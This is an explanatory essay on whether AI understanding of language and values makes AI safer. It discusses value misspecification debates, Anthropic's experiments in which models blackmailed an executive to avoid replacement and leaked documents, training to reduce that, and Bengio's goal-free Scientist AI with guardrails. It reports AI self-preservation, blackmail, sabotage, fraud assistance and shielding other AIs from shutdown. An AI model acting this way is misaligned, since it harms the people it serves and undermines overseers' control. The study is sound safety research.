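GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest for consistency, at 92.4 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between sometimes succeeding and consistently succeeding ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Average accuracy on single answers doesn't show this gap. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Much of the gap could therefore come from scattered mistakes by models that have the necessary ability.

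The scores also don't measure how often a model errs in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a model had answered incorrectly. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This gives limited support to the idea that models lack a firm connection to things in the world, but it is little evidence about whether they write sentences they don't understand.

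### Rarer errors and less checking

If models keep improving, harm from error might shrink, but it might also grow, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The share of answers that mislead someone is e × m, where e is the share of answers that contain an error and m is the share of those errors that the user misses.

Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and a careful user misses a fifth of the errors, so two wrong answers in a hundred get past the user. If a better model gets only 4 percent wrong, but the user relaxes and misses three-fifths of the errors, then 2.4 wrong answers in a hundred get past the user, and the better model does slightly more harm.

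This can't continue indefinitely, because nobody can miss more than all of the errors. Someone who already misses half can at most double that share, so a model that makes less than half as many errors will mislead them less often, however careless they become. Someone who never checked anything benefits from every improvement. Careful experts have the most to lose, because a translator who used to miss one error in 20 could come to miss all of those that remain, a share 20 times as large.

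There is reason to think that attention does slip. In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reading a chatbot's answer is a different task, so the effect could be much larger or smaller. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors at different rates in otherwise similar answers and counting how many of them readers catch. The mistakes a good model still makes may also be harder to notice, as Bender and her colleagues expected of mistakes in fluent translations.

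Software can verify proofs and catch some faults in code, so people do not have to do all the checking themselves. No comparable software exists for checking a summary of a patient's history or a translation of a stranger's post.

The total harm also depends on how many answers people use and what is at stake in each. If errors become ten times rarer and use grows twentyfold, the number of errors doubles. Marcus's point about access matters most here, because a person may read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent can carry out many steps before anyone sees the result. A company that tried an agent once on a simple task would probably see it succeed, and might then trust it with thousands of similar tasks. So the fear that better models will do more harm is most plausible when companies give models more to do after each improvement.

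Accuracy would not settle Bender's complaint about accountability, or all of Hofstadter's worry about truth, because a page can be correct without anyone vouching for it. But Bender and colleagues accept that the organisation deploying a system could be accountable for the truth of the system's output. A court or regulator could impose that responsibility without deciding whether the model understands anything.

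## Whether a model that understands human values is safer

Bender and Marcus think models' lack of understanding makes them dangerous. If they are right, a model that did understand should be safer, at least for people who rely on its answers. Some researchers also expect understanding to protect people from much more powerful machines, because those machines would understand what people meant by their orders. Others reply that a machine can know exactly what people want without sharing that goal.

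### Machines that take orders literally

Long before ChatGPT, people worried that a machine would carry out an order exactly as given, with disastrous results. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a device called the Outcome Pump that brings about whatever its user specifies. The user's elderly mother is in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws her out of the building.

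Yudkowsky also gave the device a regret button and set the device to avoid any future in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them before they can press it, which counts as a success by the device's measure. The user could add more conditions, but people care about so many things that any list is likely to leave something out.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a similar point in a 2017 talk that Matthew Barnett discusses in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Suppose the broom chooses whichever action gives the highest expected value of U, where U is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. When the broom is 99 percent sure that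 the cauldron is full, the expected value is 0.99. Another bucket might raise it to 0.991, so the broom keeps fetching water. Flooding the room doesn't lower U, which depends only on whether the cauldron is full.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a modern example of the fear. He asks what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to do so by reducing the human population to zero.

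### Mitchell's reply

Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the Munk Debate, answered Russell in the *New York Times* with *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). She finds his machine implausible because it is supposed to be far better than any human at almost everything, including general wisdom and social skills, yet it lacks the common sense to see that nobody wants the climate fixed that way.

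Mitchell argues that a machine with such wide abilities would know what people meant. She also makes the much bolder claim that this knowledge would restrain it. She thinks human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest of it. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals in the same way, as part of human society, and its common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them.

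Mitchell defends the bolder claim in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Mitchell replies that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure" rationality of this kind. She cites research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. For instance, brain systems for thought are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and people seem to understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors.

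That research describes human intelligence, and other kinds may work differently. Mitchell wrote in 2019 that she couldn't prove her view, and in 2021 that it was "not at all clear" that these attributes could be separated. This is a fair reason to doubt Bostrom's confidence, but to be reassured we would need to know that they can't be separated. Even in people, social understanding doesn't always come with good values. A skilled con artist grew up in human society, understands a victim's hopes extremely well, and uses them to take the victim's money.

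Mitchell also doubted that a machine could combine general intelligence with a computer's speed and precision. She cited *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People can't directly use their neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might have no better access to its circuits. Agents now get around this limit by writing and running a short program, much as a person uses a calculator, but far faster.

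Mitchell was still worried about the AI of the time. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), a reprint of her *New York Times* essay from November 2018, she reported that her phone had transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed", and that Google Translate had confused a pig's pen with a writing pen. Researchers had shown that a few inconspicuous stickers could make a self-driving car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. She wrote that the greatest danger was people trusting such systems too much and giving them too much autonomy without knowing their limits.

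Mitchell is close to Marcus on present systems, though she is far from Hinton on future ones. These positions are consistent because she expects harm from machines that lack common sense, but expects machines to acquire it before they become powerful enough to threaten humanity. According to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, which summarises an interview with her, she agreed with Russell's side that a system might find dangerously creative ways to reach its goals, which its programmers had neither foreseen nor wanted. She still thought that genuinely intelligent systems would probably pick up ethics as a by-product of their development.

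### Knowing values and holding them

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered this kind of argument in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", whose title became a slogan. He was replying to people who argued that an AI too stupid to understand "be good" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that an AI that does understand it can just be told to be good.

His reply depends on the order in which things happen:

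1. Developers have to give an early version of the system its goals before it is clever enough to work out what they mean.
2. If they get the goals slightly wrong, the system becomes cleverer while pursuing the wrong goals.
3. Eventually it may understand perfectly what the developers meant, and even that they would be horrified by what it is doing.
4. It will correct its goals only if the goals it already has give it a reason to.

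The developers can't avoid this problem by telling the early version to become good once it understands goodness. They would have to write that instruction in terms the early version could follow, and they could get the instruction wrong too.

MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives the example of humans, who understand the process that made them but feel no obligation to serve its purposes. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction don't decide that contraception is abhorrent.

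A system knows a set of values if it can reliably tell which outcomes people would call good or bad, and it holds those values if they govern what it does, even when another goal conflicts with them and nobody is checking. Hinton drew the same distinction in November 2026 when he separated being intelligent from "wanting what we want". This distinction is a complete answer to Mitchell's modest claim, because the genie has all the common sense it needs. It doesn't refute her bolder claim, that a mind could not become so capable without acquiring decent values, but it shows that she needs a separate argument for it.

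The first step in Bensinger's reply is weak, at least for today's AI. A language model learns a great deal about what people mean by "honest" or "cruel" from its training text before developers start turning it into an assistant, so they can use those words in the later training. In 2023, people argued at length about whether this makes alignment easier.

### Barnett and MIRI on GPT-4

Barnett's essay divides the problem of building a safe AI into two parts. Developers need a function that gives the value of any outcome, roughly as an ordinary person would judge it, and a system that cares about maximising that function. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had expected both parts to be hard. For example, Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

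Barnett said GPT-4 had made the first part look much easier. It usually did what he intended rather than what he literally asked for, and it gave sensible answers to ethical questions. A later model might therefore serve as the function, since a developer could ask it whether an outcome was good. He thought this was more than understanding, because a system could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing. He concluded that the MIRI researchers should lower their estimate of how hard alignment is.

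Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily, and that the hard part was getting those judgements into its preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get something that complicated into those preferences. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but never failed for lack of them.

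In one commenter's summary, which Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate, Yudkowsky's side says that human values are a tiny target that nobody will hit by chance, while Barnett's side says that hitting it now takes only a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Another commenter objected that a short piece of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. The reply was that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and follow all its reasoning.

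That reply deals with speed and context but leaves a problem with the judge. Suppose a model judging plans gets one in 10,000 so wrong that it rates a disaster as wonderful. Someone who asks it about a few plans will probably never notice. A system that searches a million plans for the highest rating will find about 100 of these errors, and it may well choose one of those plans, because a disaster rated wonderful can outscore a plan that is merely good. Barnett expected critics to demand better than human moral judgement and thought this unreasonable. The demand is more reasonable if a powerful system's search will turn up the judge's mistakes, even unintentionally.

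Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who shared MIRI's view of the problem, thought current models did care about people's preferences. For him the question had always been whether powerful systems would care robustly, including when they pursued their goals much harder. He said he would be more hopeful if developers could make models that users couldn't talk out of their rules, without relying on extra filters.

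Bensinger expected knowledge to come more easily than values. Reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, he said, because a fault in its reasoning will spoil its predictions in many subjects, but caring less about human welfare won't make it worse at astrophysics. A commenter answered that training can bite back too, if developers penalise bad conduct as consistently as they penalise bad predictions. Bensinger replied with the example of a system that wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that pleasing its programmers will let it do so. It would behave well throughout training, so training would have nothing to correct.

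The two sides agreed about more than the tone of the argument suggests.

| Question | Barnett | Yudkowsky and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| Did MIRI expect a superintelligence to misunderstand human values? | No, and he denied having said so. | No. |
| Did language ability arrive earlier than MIRI expected? | Yes. | Yes. Bensinger said that neither of them had predicted it, and that it changed some of their views about AI. |
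| Does GPT-4 care about human values? | He did not claim that it does. | Its ability to predict them gives no reason to think so. |
| Has anyone fully solved the problem of specifying human values? | No, but GPT-4 is probably on the way to an adequate solution. | No. Predicting how people talk about morality is not what a superintelligence should be aiming at. |
| Do language models make alignment look easier? | Yes, because specifying values was supposed to be one of the hard parts. | Slightly, Yudkowsky said, but the opacity of deep learning is a much larger reason for pessimism. |

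Bensinger also conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about how hard it is to give a system the intended goals at all. A year later, Barnett wrote that his language had been careless. He restated his main point that many people around 2015 imagined an AI that would follow a slightly flawed goal to a disastrous extreme, while language models generally carry out instructions as the user meant them. This accurately describes ordinary use. It is strong evidence against the magic broom as a picture of current AI, but much weaker evidence against Bensinger's pi calculator, which also follows instructions.

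Some people have lowered their estimates of the risk for reasons like Barnett's. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes a five-year fall in its writer's estimate mainly to properties of language models and to progress in aligning them. The writer still doubts that researchers will finish the work in time.

One of the best questions in the thread was how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them. Putting a model in a situation where it can't both act well and achieve its goal is a more promising way to find out than rereading essays from 2008, which can't settle the question.

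### Models that call an act wrong and do it

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies. Each model acted as an agent handling email for a fictional company. It received information that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible had a secret he would not want exposed. The researchers arranged the scenario so that blackmail appeared to be the only way to prevent the replacement.

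When the model faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 percent of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, and GPT-4o in 15 percent. When the model had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's priorities, Claude Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 86 percent of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. No model attempted blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict.

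Some models described the act as wrong in their written reasoning before they carried it out. Grok 3 Beta called blackmail risky and unethical, then decided it might be the most effective option. Neither ignorance of the rules nor a failure to see what the company would have wanted explains this. When the researchers added explicit instructions against using personal affairs as leverage and against leaking confidential information, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent, and its rate of leaking documents in a similar scenario fell from 96 to 75 percent.

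These scenarios were artificial, and the researchers had adjusted them until two of the Claude models misbehaved. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. To check whether the models were only playing along with an obvious test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. One would expect the opposite if the model misbehaved because it thought nothing was at stake. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision, so neither this comparison nor Grok's remark about ethics is conclusive.

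The results support Mitchell's modest claim, since the models had the common sense to see what was wrong, but they count against her bolder claim that values and social judgment would restrain a machine. She could reply that these models were not generally intelligent in her sense. That may be true, but then her argument doesn't show that we are safe from systems that can do a lot of damage before they reach general intelligence.

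The results fit Bensinger's slogan better, but not the story behind it, because nobody had written a flawed goal into an early version of Claude that then became more intelligent. The goals in the prompt also mattered a great deal, even though the model's knowledge of ethics stayed the same. In a scenario without any threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 57 percent of runs when the researchers told it to promote American interests, and in 2 percent when they told it to put ethical principles first.

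### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the blackmail to a gap in training. Nearly all the examples Anthropic used to teach Claude 4 models good conduct were ordinary conversations without tools. When put in charge of a company's email, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how an AI behaves in a tense story, and much of that was probably science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

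If this is right, the model does know human values, but that knowledge doesn't determine whose values it will act on. A model trained on a library of books knows the values of both heroes and villains, and can write convincingly as either.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI faced a temptation similar to those in their tests and resisted it. This helped surprisingly little. They then changed the examples so that the AI more often explained its values as well as refusing. Finally, they trained it on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

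| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of training text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 percent |
| Resisting temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15 percent |
| Resisting temptation and explaining why | About 30 million tokens | About 3 percent |
| Resisting temptation and explaining why | About 85 million tokens | About 1 percent |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1 percent |

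The last row is the most impressive, because those conversations look very different from the tests. In them, the AI has no tools and someone else faces the dilemma. The model trained on them also did better than the others on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

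It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. Claude produced the advice by writing a first answer and then rewriting it to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent, even though the first answers were also advice on dilemmas. The rewritten answers may have given better reasons, but they may also have been better in other ways, such as showing more plainly what a good assistant does. The researchers attribute much of their success to the quality and variety of the training data.

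Still, training on explanations is one answer to Bensinger's 2023 request for concrete ways in which good language ability would help with alignment. One commenter had suggested another, making systems think aloud in text that people could read. Training on explanations would be useless on a system that couldn't follow them, so understanding does contribute to safety here by giving developers a better way to train. However, the model could already follow explanations perfectly well before this training, when its rate was 22 percent, so developers had to make use of that understanding in training.

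It is harder to tell whether the model then holds the values. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. They also warn that training a model directly on temptations like those in the tests may not improve its conduct in other situations, and so can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never attempted blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

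According to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. These scores are encouraging about blackmail but are weaker evidence about other behavior, particularly because newer models may have read about the test. To rule this out in their own experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training predated Anthropic's report on the test.

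Newer models do fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. The whistleblowing complicates the idea that good values make a model safe. A model might encourage someone to report an employer because it cares about the people the employer is harming, and the company that deployed it would still call this a failure of alignment. Many people would welcome this behaviour if the model were right about the employer, but would be alarmed if it had misread an email.

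It isn't clear how well training on reasons prepares a model for cases like these. Kutasov and colleagues tested their best methods mainly on a few kinds of misconduct in older models, and an agent with real access to a company's systems will meet situations that nobody thought to include.

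## Yoshua Bengio: understanding without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio would like to build a system that understands the world extremely well but has no goals. He came to this idea after completely changing his mind about how dangerous AI is. Anthropic's researchers instead try to make a capable model safe by teaching it good values.

### "I used to say the same thing"

In a 2017 TED talk, Bengio urged his audience to "set aside your fears" about AI. He said machines were still very far from even a two-year-old's mastery of many aspects of the world. Today, LeCun gives much the same reason for not worrying. When Lambert pointed out the resemblance in the June 2023 New Statesman interview, Bengio conceded, "I used to say the same thing," and added, "But then came ChatGPT."

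ChatGPT did not have a toddler's grasp of the world either, but Bengio was stunned by how good it was at conversation. He had thought machines were decades away from passing the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell from a conversation whether the other party is human. He was also stunned that the improvement had come without a major scientific advance, mostly from more data and more powerful computers, which he called "putting more juice into the machine". He thought he knew roughly what was still missing, and that researchers might need only a few years to supply it.

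ChatGPT overturned Bengio's forecast more than his premise. A machine could lack a two-year-old's sense of how objects behave and still do things he had thought were decades away, so such gaps are a poor guide to how much time is left. LeCun can still reply that the missing ideas will be hard to find.

The change upset Bengio. He told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he had "no notion of how we could fix the problem".

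### The argument of May 2023

Bengio (2023) set out his new view in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay he posted on 22 May. In outline, he argued:

1. Human-level AI is possible.
2. Digital machines have advantages over brains, so AI systems that reached the human level would together be superhuman.
3. Someone could build such systems with the autonomy to act and with goals that would be catastrophic for humanity.
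4. Some people may do this, on purpose or by mistake.
5. So there is some chance of a catastrophe.

The second step resembles Hinton's point about copies that pool what they learn. But Hinton usually starts from understanding and then has to add a premise about goals, while Bengio treats goals as separate from the start. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarises Bengio's contrast between tools, such as toasters and calculators, and AI systems that work out for themselves how to achieve a goal people give them.

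Bengio's scenarios range from people deliberately using AI for genocide to accidents caused by misalignment. In the deliberate cases a person supplies the goal, so there is no need to explain how a machine would come to want anything. He told Lambert that autonomy was "just a layer" that somebody could add to a superintelligent system. He replied "I wish" when Lambert raised Andreessen's claim that AI is no more alive than a toaster.

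The argument shows that a dangerous system could exist, but not that it would succeed. Other people would also have powerful AI systems and could use them for defence. That would help only if they could trust their own systems, and Bengio has since tried to design a trustworthy one.

### A system that only answers questions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost no way to act on the world. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a program trained only to estimate how likely each label is for a picture has no preference about what the picture shows.

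The researchers therefore propose a "Scientist AI", which would be intelligent but have no goals and could only give probabilities. Its world model would form theories of cause and effect that explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to work out how probable an answer is. Unlike LeCun, who wants a world model so that a machine can choose its actions, Bengio wants one only for answering questions.

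The paper describes the mathematics in words. A theory gets more weight if it makes the observed data likely and if it is short. Each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its starting weight. If T is a theory and D is the data,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T),

where P(T) is the starting weight and ∝ means "is proportional to". To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the system averages the predictions of all the theories, using these weights:

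P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over every theory T.

Suppose several patients fall ill after taking a new drug. One theory is that the drug is harmless and the illnesses are a coincidence. The other is that the drug harms people with kidney disease. The second theory takes three more bits to write down, so it starts with an eighth of the first one's weight. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

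| | Drug is harmless | Drug harms kidney patients |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 1/8 |
| Probability of the observed illnesses | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Product of the two | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Share of belief | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the next kidney patient falls ill | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The system puts the risk at 2/3 × 0.02 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.18, or 18 percent, which is a good reason to wait. A system that adopted only the more probable theory would put the risk at 2 percent and might approve the drug. If the next kidney patient took the drug and fell ill, the probability of the second theory would rise from a third to about 93 percent.

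For real questions there are far too many theories to list. It is easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it has rained, but working backwards from wet grass to rain means considering snow, sprinklers and everything else that might have wet it. Bengio and his colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the answer. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page even though playing it well takes a large network. Similar methods have worked on small problems, but the paper says researchers still have to show that these methods can scale up.

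LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing the design. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that LawZero's models would give probabilities instead of definite answers. This could also reduce harm from errors, if people pay attention to the probabilities.

### What people say and what is true

Most of what a system can learn about the world comes from people, who lie, exaggerate and make mistakes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) deal with this by labelling the training data. They label a sentence from a website as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time, and label only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs as facts.

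If somebody writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why. It must consider whether the Earth is flat, but everything else it has learned about the planet makes a false belief shared by a group of people a much better explanation. A user can later ask about the shape of the Earth in the format for facts and get the system's own estimate instead of an imitation of what somebody would say.

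In a 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that today's language models already represent what is true and then distort it to achieve their goals. Bengio completely agreed. He thinks training will favour keeping track of the truth because it helps so much with prediction. So he attributes a good deal of understanding to current models, but complains that nobody can be sure they will report what they understand honestly.

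### Why more understanding need not mean more danger

The 2025 paper claims that "understanding is intrinsically safer than acting". Bengio usually compares an AI that only understands to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people will use it foolishly. Improving the model's understanding of storms doesn't make it any more likely to cause one.

Whether this holds for a much more intelligent system depends on its training. A predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions might learn to lie so that people give it more computing power, or to make the world easier to predict by getting rid of people. Bengio would train the system only to explain a fixed collection of past data, and he would not let developers choose between versions based on what happened after their release. The system could then predict the effects of its own answers without having been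 rewarded for causing them.

In the previous section's terms, such a system should know human values without holding them or any others. More computing power should also bring its answers closer to the single correct probability for each question. Bengio and his colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make the system safer, but to make an agent with bad goals more dangerous.

The 2026 paper puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

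P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be grouped by roughly how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

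The researchers prove that the limit follows from their assumptions, but they have no measured values for C or R. They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. This is plausible for an elaborate plot, but the paper explicitly leaves out harm that could follow from a single wrong answer. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards an answer for its consequences.

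Bengio told Wiblin that a network with random connections could hardly do any evil. That is true, but such a network can hardly do anything at all. R also has to be tiny among highly accurate predictors, and it is much harder to have reliable intuitions about those.

### Adding goals from outside

A system that can predict the consequences of any action is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the action, and feed back the result. The 2025 paper admits this, and also admits that somebody could ask the system how to build a weapon. It proposes having a second copy of the Scientist AI estimate the probability of harm and withhold the answer if the probability is above a set limit. It adds that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

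By 2026 Bengio planned to build an agent this way himself. He told Wiblin that he had put too much emphasis on systems that don't act, when the world was demanding agents. His agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

The agent's search could find mistakes in the guardrail, just as it could in a model that judges plans. Bengio concedes that no guardrail can withstand an opponent trained to defeat it. He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, and training it so that the agent avoids cases where the guardrail is uncertain. The guardrail would also estimate how reliable its answers are and reject anything it could not judge.

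This would work against mistakes the guardrail can recognise as uncertain, but confident mistakes would still get through. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can cover the agent, but the proof in the July 2026 paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. He also acknowledges that none of this would stop a person from removing the guardrail and telling the system to fend for itself.

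### Goals that appear in training

A predictor might also acquire goals that nobody gave it. The 2025 paper classifies a language model trained only to predict human text as having no goals, but warns that the model imitates people who have them. In 2026 Bengio went further, telling Wiblin that models inherit a drive for self-preservation from that training. His evidence was that AI systems had disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He found this behavior very human, but hard to explain as a way for a system to achieve its own goals.

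Other explanations are possible. In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio himself writes that agents with overlapping goals have good reason to work together, which could include keeping each other running. But if he is right about imitation, prediction alone does not make a system safe, and its safety depends heavily on whether it learns to explain what people say or to say it itself. For this reason, the 2026 design does not start from an existing language model.

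A more worrying possibility is that a system with hidden goals develops inside the network and answers honestly except when lying would serve those goals. Bengio and his colleagues reply that it would have to lie consistently about safety, and that training would penalise the worse predictions that result. The overall system also has to state the steps of its reasoning as sentences and give each a probability, so a false conclusion should conflict with the steps that lead to it. The researchers accept that some beliefs inside the network might never appear in words.

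Even an honest prediction can change the outcome. If people trust the system enough, they might vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win. Either prediction would then come true, so the system would in effect be choosing the winner. Bengio proposes that the system work out what would happen if it gave a particular answer, and that separate software, with rules people can inspect, choose between self-fulfilling answers.

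### Whether companies would use it

Companies make money from agents that carry out tasks, and a system that only estimates probabilities may look like a poor substitute. Bengio thinks companies take risks because they are competing, and that most would choose a safe method if it were just as capable. His system could use the same kinds of network and raw data as current models. He also thinks it might reason better, because it would have to break an argument into steps and test each one.

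Wiblin raised the concern that such a system would be clumsy in practice. A year or two earlier, models that knew a lot had struggled to use a web page until developers trained them to act. Bengio replied that his system could learn from records of what other agents had done and what happened next. It could also calculate which experiment would be most informative and leave researchers to carry it out. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody will know whether they would make the system as useful as its competitors until someone trains one.

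Another obstacle is that a company that wanted a guardrail as capable as its agent would need roughly twice the computing power for training. Bengio told Wiblin that a guardrail could need less because it specialises in harm. His 2025 paper said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so using less computing power is possible only if the guardrail's specialisation makes up for its smaller size.

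Wiblin also explained why many safety researchers prefer to improve existing models. If patching them cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 percent, that would do four times as much good as cutting it from 10 percent to zero. Bengio answered that people should try both, because even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him. He may be right that his approach gets too little money for what it could achieve, but the objection is strong if patching works and time is short.

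### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists when Bengio spoke to Wiblin, and he expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. He thought this would pay for a demonstration, after which companies or governments would have to fund a full-sized system.

The July 2026 paper presents the mathematical argument and lists what the training must achieve, but it does not yet give an algorithm for labelling the data. It cites a 2026 study by LawZero researchers, which found that language models can recognise random disturbances in their own internal activity. Developers use one of these disturbances, called dropout, during training, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that models might be able to tell when they are being trained. The study's finding supports their worry about current models but doesn't test their proposed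 alternative.

On 10 November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first be used to check the actions of agents that run on models such as Claude and Gemini, and to block any that are too risky. Bengio had told Wiblin that an early, "scrappy" version would probably not meet the conditions of the proof. He also wanted to train existing models further with the new method to see whether they became more honest without losing capability. The results would be useful evidence, but ordinary tests can't confirm a failure rate as low as the theory implies.

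### Confident about the method, alarmed about the race

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was losing control of the technology and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reported that he worried society was not ready for what was coming. His confidence is about AI that people could build, so it is compatible with his alarm about the AI that companies are building.

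He does not base that alarm on any claim about machine consciousness. In his September essay, he explains that he uses "seeks" for an AI system as one might for a plant that seeks sunlight. Training has made certain behaviour more likely, and treating the behaviour as the pursuit of a goal helps people predict it.

Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter. A system without goals of its own would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a system that understood people better would be more useful to anyone who wanted to control them. He told Wiblin that countries should agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate one another.

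## What surveys and experiments show about belief in understanding and estimates of danger

Hinton, LeCun, Marcus and the others hold almost every possible combination of views on understanding and danger, but a few famous people may not be typical. If most researchers reasoned as Hinton does, those who think models can understand language would be more afraid of AI than those who don't. In a 2022 survey, the same researchers answered questions about both topics.

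### Language researchers in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, questioned people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Although 480 people completed it, the published results cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues. (Mitchell and Krakauer give the larger number in their review.)

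In a survey by Michael and colleagues, 51 percent of those who took a side agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. The figure rose to 67 percent for a model that also learned from sources such as images. These questions were about what some model could do, so a person could agree and still think GPT-3 understood nothing. The researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought their field should.

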